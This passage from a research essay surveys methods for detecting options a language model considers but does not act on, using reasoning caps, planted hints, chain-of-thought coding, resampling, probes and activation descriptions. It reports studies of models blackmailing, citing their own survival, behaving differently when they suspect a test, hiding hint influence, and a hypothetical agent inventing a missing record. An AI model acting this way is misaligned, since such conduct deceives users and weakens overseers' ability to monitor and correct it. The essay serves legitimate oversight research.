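
### Reasoning caps in place of deadlines

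Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers can limit its length or forbid it. A limit seems to play the same role as the 1.5-second deadline in speeded studies. If a model's answer is that the hijacking is impossible when it writes no reasoning, but possible after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one could say that the model excludes immoral actions by default and that reasoning corrects this.

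Capping a model's reasoning is only loosely analogous to giving a person a deadline. A deadline interrupts a process that goes on in the person whether or not they say anything, but a cap removes text that the model would have used as input for its later steps. The cap also doesn't change the computation behind each token, which is the same for the first token as for the thousandth. And while people have had practice at answering in a hurry, reasoning that is cut off in the middle may be rare in a model's training text, so a strange answer might be a reaction to the truncation.

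The length of a model's output is also a poor measure of time. Faster hardware produces the same text in less time, and one model may use 50 tokens for a step that takes another model 500. Even if models wrote most about the problems that take people longest, output length and people's response times might both reflect difficulty. Response times have the same ambiguity.

Some evidence suggests that more thinking does not correct a model's first answer in the way the default account would predict. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before sampling, and its error fell only from 0.52 to 0.43. When they had it work through a sampling algorithm, the error was 0.48, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model's random numbers were not random. Sivaprasad and colleagues instead tried a second look, asking a model to score how likely each glubbing number was to belong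 to the list. The scores tended to be biased in the same direction as the answers being checked, with higher scores for large numbers when large numbers had good grades and for small numbers when small ones did.

A study with caps can still be useful if it uses the same controls as the speeded experiments. If a short cap also makes the model say that taking a taxi is impossible, the cap has made its answers worse in general.

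### Training and the appearance of a test

In a language model, the nearest counterpart of social desirability bias is the training that rewards answers people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their versions after such training. They measured how well each model's probabilities predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation.

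The base model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the researchers' quality checks. The trained models were better at predicting one-off games, by about four to one, choices between lotteries, by about two to one, and the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues infer that training moves a model from what people do towards what they endorse. People bluff and retaliate after the first round of a game, while their one-off decisions are closer to the textbook answer.

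The base models still did better in more than 90 percent of the comparisons even when the researchers prompted models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish or an emotional person. This suggests that in an option-generation study, telling a trained model to include bad ideas may not recover the options that a base model would produce.

Comparing a base model with its trained version shows what training changed, but not whether the trained model suppresses an option that is still there. A person who withholds the hijacking has thought of it, and might report it on an anonymous form. Training may instead have changed the chance of the option itself and left nothing to withhold, so the base model's answers aren't necessarily a more honest version of the trained model's. A base model also continues texts by all sorts of writers, so it may complete the driver's story with a hijacking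 because the story has started to read like a thriller.

The prompt can also reveal that a scenario is a test. Invented company names, unusually tidy files and a conveniently placed temptation all make a task look artificial. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test, and their outputs may differ when it seems to be one. Suppose an agent falsifies records in 2 percent of runs when nothing suggests a test, and never when something does. If 90 percent of the test runs contain a cue, the expected rate in the test is 0.2 percent, a tenth of the rate in real use. In 1,000 test runs, the researcher would expect two cases and see none about 13 percent of the time.

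Researchers can estimate how realism affects the rate by running versions of the same task that differ in how realistic they are. If the rate rises with realism, this suggests that the artificial versions understate it. If the rate stays the same, the result is reassuring only for tasks no more realistic than the most realistic version tested.

### A missing inspection record

A hypothetical study shows how these methods can be combined. An agent has to complete a warehouse's monthly fire-safety form, which asks for the date and result of each of twelve extinguisher checks. The record of one check is missing. The agent could search the shared folder, email the caretaker, leave the field blank with a note or make up the entry. The researchers run each of three versions of the task 1,000 times.

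| Instruction | Runs in which the made-up entry appears |
|---|---|
| Complete the form | 0, as an action |
| List what you could do about the missing record | 12, as an item on the list |
| Say what a supervisor should guard against | 840, as a warning |

The 840 warnings rule out the simplest explanation of the zero, that the model does not associate a missing record with an invented one. They do not show that the agent considered inventing a record while it filled in the form. Asking a model what to guard against prompts it to name bad actions, just as asking someone to name a crime brings murder to mind, and a model can describe a fraud without being at all likely to commit it.

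The model listed the made-up entry as a course of action in 12 of 1,000 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.1 percent. The rate depends on the instructions. The model may stop after five items, its training may have made it less likely to list dishonest options, or "could" may work like "should" in the prompt. Asking for 20 options, explicitly including unacceptable ones, would test these explanations. So would counting how often the model lists an innocent but unusual option, such as phoning the extinguisher's manufacturer. If the new instructions raise the made-up entry from 12 lists to 600 but the phone call only from 12 to 30, the first instructions made the model less likely to list the dishonest option in particular.

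Of the three numbers, only the zero measures what the agent does. It doesn't show whether the agent wrote about inventing the entry and decided against it. The lists don't show this either, because they come from different runs. In experiments with people, the person who writes the list also made the decision.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found a real example of this pattern in a harmless setting. They asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill or hiking jacket, 40 times per model for each product. Craftsman appeared on none of the 240 drill lists, and L.L.Bean appeared on none of the 240 jacket lists.

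| Prompt | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | 0% | 0% |
| Description of a shopper and their needs | 35% | 5% |
| Cues drawn from the brand's own marketing | 81% | 89% |

The models could produce both brands but did not list them in response to a plain request. Nobody has a motive to conceal a hiking jacket, so its absence from the plain list and frequent appearance after a cue is not evidence of concealment. The same holds for the made-up entry.

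Malthouse and colleagues could see what was missing because they had drawn up much of their list of competing brands from market data. There is no such list of options for dealing with a missing record, so the researchers have to decide in advance to look for the option of making up an entry. They will not notice that a dishonest option is missing if they did not think of it themselves.

### Zero cases in 1,000 runs

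A zero does not mean that the agent never makes up an entry. Let *p* be the true chance that it does so in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is

P(no cases) = (1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

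p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 runs, the upper bound is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of studies this size would have zero cases.

| Runs without a case | Upper bound on the rate | Cases in 100,000 forms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

An agent that passed the test of 1,000 runs could therefore invent up to 300 entries a year at a firm that processes 100,000 forms a year. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the researchers would need 300,000 runs with no invented entries.

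The right *n* is often smaller than the number of runs. If the agent noticed the missing record in only 400 of the 1,000 runs, it had no occasion to invent anything in the other 600, and the bound rises to 3/400, or 0.75 percent. In the brand study, 240 lists without Craftsman give a bound of about 1.3 percent for the six models together, but each model produced only 40 lists, so the bound for any one of them is about 7 percent. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, 1,000 runs are nearly the same run repeated, and the formula does not apply.

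The formula also covers only the situation that the researchers tested. Suppose that 2 percent of real forms refuse to accept a blank field, and that the agent always invents an entry on those forms and never on the rest. If the researchers pick one form at random and run it 1,000 times, they have a 98 percent chance of seeing no cases and reporting a bound of 0.3 percent. If they run 1,000 different forms once each, they should see about 20 cases. If they run 50 forms 20 times each and see no cases, they can conclude only that fewer than about 6 percent of forms (3/50) reliably cause the agent to invent an entry.

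## Reading a model's written reasoning and internal activity

The warehouse agent made up no inspection records in 1,000 runs, but it may have thought of doing so. Researchers can look for unused options like this in the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, and in the numbers that the network computes as it writes.

Written reasoning is a model's closest equivalent to thinking aloud, since both happen during the decision, but the model also works from what it has written. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether chain-of-thought (CoT) text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares the text to a scratchpad that helps with tasks needing memory or planning. If that is right, the text should be most complete for long problems. A model can think of a false date and drop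 the idea without a scratchpad, much as a driver can reject a hijacking before saying a word.

### Coding the reasoning for plans

To use the text as evidence, a researcher saves the reasoning from every run, splits it into sentences and gives each sentence a code. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a test in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. An automatic labeller sorted sentences into six kinds, including spotting leverage over someone, generating a plan and carrying it out. A study of options also needs to record what happens to each plan. These are invented sentences from the warehouse agent:

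| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| "I could email the caretaker." | Option mentioned |
| "I could copy last month's date, but that would be false." | Option mentioned and rejected |
| "Checks are usually mid-month, so I'll put the 14th." | Option adopted |
| "The instructions say not to invent entries." | Prohibition, counted separately |

The last code matters most. Suppose 31 of the 1,000 texts mention making up the entry as something the agent could do, and another 110 only repeat the rule against it. A coder who counts both groups will report that the option came up in 14 percent of runs instead of 3 percent. Two people should therefore code a sample separately and compare their results.

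The 31 mentions are good evidence that the option came up in those runs, but its absence from the other 969 texts is weak evidence that it did not come up there, unless written reasoning is reasonably complete.

### Planted hints

To test whether written reasoning is complete, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they assume that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged hints that influenced the answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

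Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. To measure acknowledgement of the hint, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on it. Young also used a separate procedure that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and three models |
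|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 54% | 97% |
| Answer hidden in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| "The automatic grader expects this" | 78% | 81% |
| Answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79% | 88% |
| All five | 70% | 83% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent on the first measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that differences between the tests (more explicit hints and a different judge) and updates to the model may explain the gap.

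When the hint was a professor's opinion, nearly every text mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the opinion as a reason for the answer. A researcher who wants to know what came to mind needs only the mention, so for this purpose the reasoning is more complete than one would conclude from the lower figure.

Models also acknowledged the most improper hint most often. Young cites an earlier study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. People tend to leave disreputable things off their lists, while these models seem more likely to write them down. But the hints were in the prompt, and models may treat improper options they come up with themselves differently.

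The test can also make reasoning look less complete than it is, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer. If the added text moved the answer to the hinted option by accident in 2 percent of runs, about 600 of the 10,276 cases would be accidents, in which the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

Researchers should read a model's reasoning, because it leaves out much less than the final answer does. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 88 percent of the reasoning texts and 29 percent of the final answers.

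*Value Leakage* (2026) points out that recent models often ignore hints, which leaves fewer cases to study, although a newer set of tests is titled *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, since it compresses a large computation into a few sentences. They found that mentions of hints rose greatly when they drew more texts per question.

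That result is useful for option studies. If each text has a 25 percent chance of mentioning a hint, the chance that at least one of eight texts mentions it is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90 percent

If a quarter of the questions always produced a mention and the rest never did, the share of questions with a mention would stay at 25 percent however many texts the researcher drew. A rise therefore means that omissions are partly due to chance, and that repeated runs can recover some of what a single text leaves out, though not an option that the model never writes down. Training can also make written reasoning less informative, particularly when it rewards the model for what the text contains.

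### Resampling from the middle of the reasoning

An option mentioned in the reasoning may have had no effect on what the agent did. To find out, researchers cut the text just before the mention and run the model many times from that point. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this for each sentence to estimate how much that sentence affects the answer.

Suppose that one warehouse text contains the sentence "I could copy last month's date, but that would be false", after which the agent emails the caretaker. The researcher deletes that sentence and everything after it, then runs the model 1,000 times from that point. The next sentence mentions a false date in 400 continuations, and the agent emails the caretaker in 75 percent of those, compared with 60 percent of the other 600. Because the next sentence was sampled at random, the 15-point difference (plus or minus about 6) estimates the effect of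 raising the idea. With only 100 continuations, the margin would be about 18 points and the result would be inconclusive.

A model may also bring the idea back in a later sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts this took. They used four models, with 20 texts from each that ended in blackmail and 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 between outcomes with and without them. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

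One weakness is that selecting continuations in which an idea never returns may also select for other differences that affect the outcome.

A researcher who types "I could make up the date" into an agent's reasoning may learn little about how the agent treats its own ideas. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the effects on blackmail were small. The handwritten sentences often read as out of place, and the model carried on as before. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

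Resampling can also reveal the influence of something the text never mentions. For 40 questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They pasted increasingly long portions of it under the same question without the hint and resampled the rest. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in reasoning written with the hint.

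These methods measure influence, but the consideration set also includes options that people reject at once. Even if deleting the sentence about last month's date changes nothing, the option still came up in that run.

### Probes

When the written reasoning doesn't mention an option, researchers can examine the network's internal activity. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers.

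To build one for invented records, a researcher would collect runs of many tasks and label each run by whether the agent planned a false entry. They would save the activations from one layer at a chosen token, such as the last one before the reasoning starts, and fit

P(false entry planned) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* contains a weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on runs that were not used to fit it.

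A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property. It does not show that the model uses this information, which could be left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements and found that the internal features that best matched the probe's weights were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. The researchers could identify the features that did only by changing them and watching the output.

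### Candidate rhymes

A probe can find only what the researcher has labelled in advance, but a second approach derives the concepts from the data. Researchers train an additional network to reproduce part of the model's computation with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "rabbit". Researchers can trace which features promote which others, then suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model to check that the output changes as expected.

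Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their best-known example, the prompt gave the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time could write most of that line before settling on a rhyme. The word "habit" never appeared in the output, which makes this the clearest case of a model representing an option it did not write.

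Lindsey and colleagues tested whether these features affected the line by suppressing some planned words and injecting others at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line so that it led towards "habit". They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

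The injections show that a word represented at the line break can determine how the line ends, but they do not show that the model had been considering "green", since the researchers put it there. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence about unwritten options, because "habit" was already active and the model then switched to it.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features missed some plans or the model does not always plan. Later studies suggest that the ability to plan rhymes varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of models and could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took on the new rhyme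 up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because these models relied on the last word of the first line rather than on the information the probes had found.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word later and also shapes the words leading up to that word. They give the example of a model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its later numbers, but the task needs no planning. In Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" helped produce "an" instead of "a" before the noun appeared. But when these models completed couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

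### Putting activations into words

Reading features one by one is slow, and a researcher may have no feature for a complicated plan. Other methods describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on about a million examples. A researcher can then ask, for instance, whether an agent is planning to invent a date.

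Asking an activation oracle about a specific option resembles the yes-or-no check with people and has the same weakness, because the question supplies the option. The oracle may give a plausible answer without reading it from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check.

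Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. One model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers score the result as

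1 − (average reconstruction error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount. They could omit an option that the model represents only faintly.

The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, on the carrot poem, and it described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

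The descriptions also contain false statements, including quotations from text that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the prompt, so it is less certain how often the descriptions are wrong about plans.

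### Plans in agents

Studies in 2026 extended these methods from rhymes to actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions to use a tool, such as a search function, or answer without one. A probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks.

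The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from using a tool, which reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the tasks. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case a user asked for a song, but the only tool controlled the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it could not play music, but after the push it argued in its reasoning for setting the volume to 100. The models often wrote justifications for choices that the researchers had imposed, which is another reason not to assume that an agent acted as it did because it adopted or rejected a plan in the text.

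*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the upcoming moves of an agent navigating a space, with four possible moves at each step. The probes predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, far above the 0.1 percent expected by chance.

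These probes predict what the agent will do, but a consideration set also includes options it will not choose, and there is less evidence about those. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions represent an evaluation of each option and settle on a winner before producing its letter, but the question supplied the options. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used problems with two correct paths and tested whether the computation before the answer contained more information about the correct path the model did not take than about a decoy. The ratio of information about the untaken path to information about the decoy was larger in the study's better-performing model.

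*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how such a test can go wrong. Suppose the warehouse agent can either email the caretaker or invent the date. A probe that detects the plan to email can identify the other option by elimination, even if the activations contain no trace of it. Sion therefore built pairs of simple symbolic worlds in which the model made the same choice from the same candidates, but a different unchosen path led onward. The probe picked that path 52.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance (*p* = 0.18), although it had passed checks on signals known to be present. Sion does not conclude that the model ignored the other paths, because the result covers one probe, one place in the network and one kind of problem.

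### Other reasons for a concept to be active

Suppose a probe for invented records responds in 300 of the 1,000 warehouse runs. The concept could be active for several reasons, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

| Why the concept is active | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions falsified records | Keep the wording but supply all twelve records |
| The instructions forbid invented entries | Remove the prohibition |
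| The gap looks like a sign of fraud | Have the model review somebody else's form with the same gap |
| The agent is weighing a false entry | Change the activity and see whether the agent's choice changes |

Prohibitions make internal activity harder to interpret. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to write a sentence while not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's representation was weaker than when models were told to think about it, but still above the baseline. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found the same order, with suppressed concepts much easier to recover than absent ones. An agent told never to falsify records may therefore show activity for falsification in every run because of the instruction alone.

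In safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer, not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model was recognizing a mismatch rather than planning to mislead the user. A second method suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result.

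### When a search finds nothing

If a probe never detects an option, that is weak evidence that the agent did not consider it. The probe may be too simple, or it may read the wrong layer or token. In a blackmail test, the method used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning. They had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the method found no sign of the suspicion even in tokens next to where the model wrote it.

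Examining only a sample of tokens is most likely to miss options that the agent drops quickly, which are also the easiest to miss in people's lists. For example, if an option is active at 5 of 3,000 tokens, 50 randomly chosen tokens will include at least one of the five only about 8 percent of the time.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

To show that the warehouse agent considered a false entry without writing about it, researchers would have to decide in advance what the probe should detect, which is a representation of entering a false date as the agent's own next step, after it finds the gap and before it acts. They would then test the probe on the 31 runs whose reasoning does mention the idea, using only tokens before the mention so that the probe isn't just detecting the words. If it responds in 28 of the 31, it detects about 90 percent of such cases, and no response in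 another run is some evidence that the agent did not consider a false entry there. The probe should also not respond in the comparison runs, where the words or the prohibition are present but there is no gap to fill.

The last step is an intervention modeled on the "rabbit" and "habit" example. Researchers would suppress the representation of emailing the caretaker and see whether the agent turns to the false entry more often in runs where the probe had responded than in runs where it had not. If the agent had rejected the false entry as dishonest, this might produce no change, so they would also weaken the representation of dishonesty. They would suppress unrelated representations of similar strength to check whether any disturbance has the same effect. Injecting the idea of the false entry would not be enough, because the poems ended in "green" when researchers injected it, whether or not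 the model had been considering that word.
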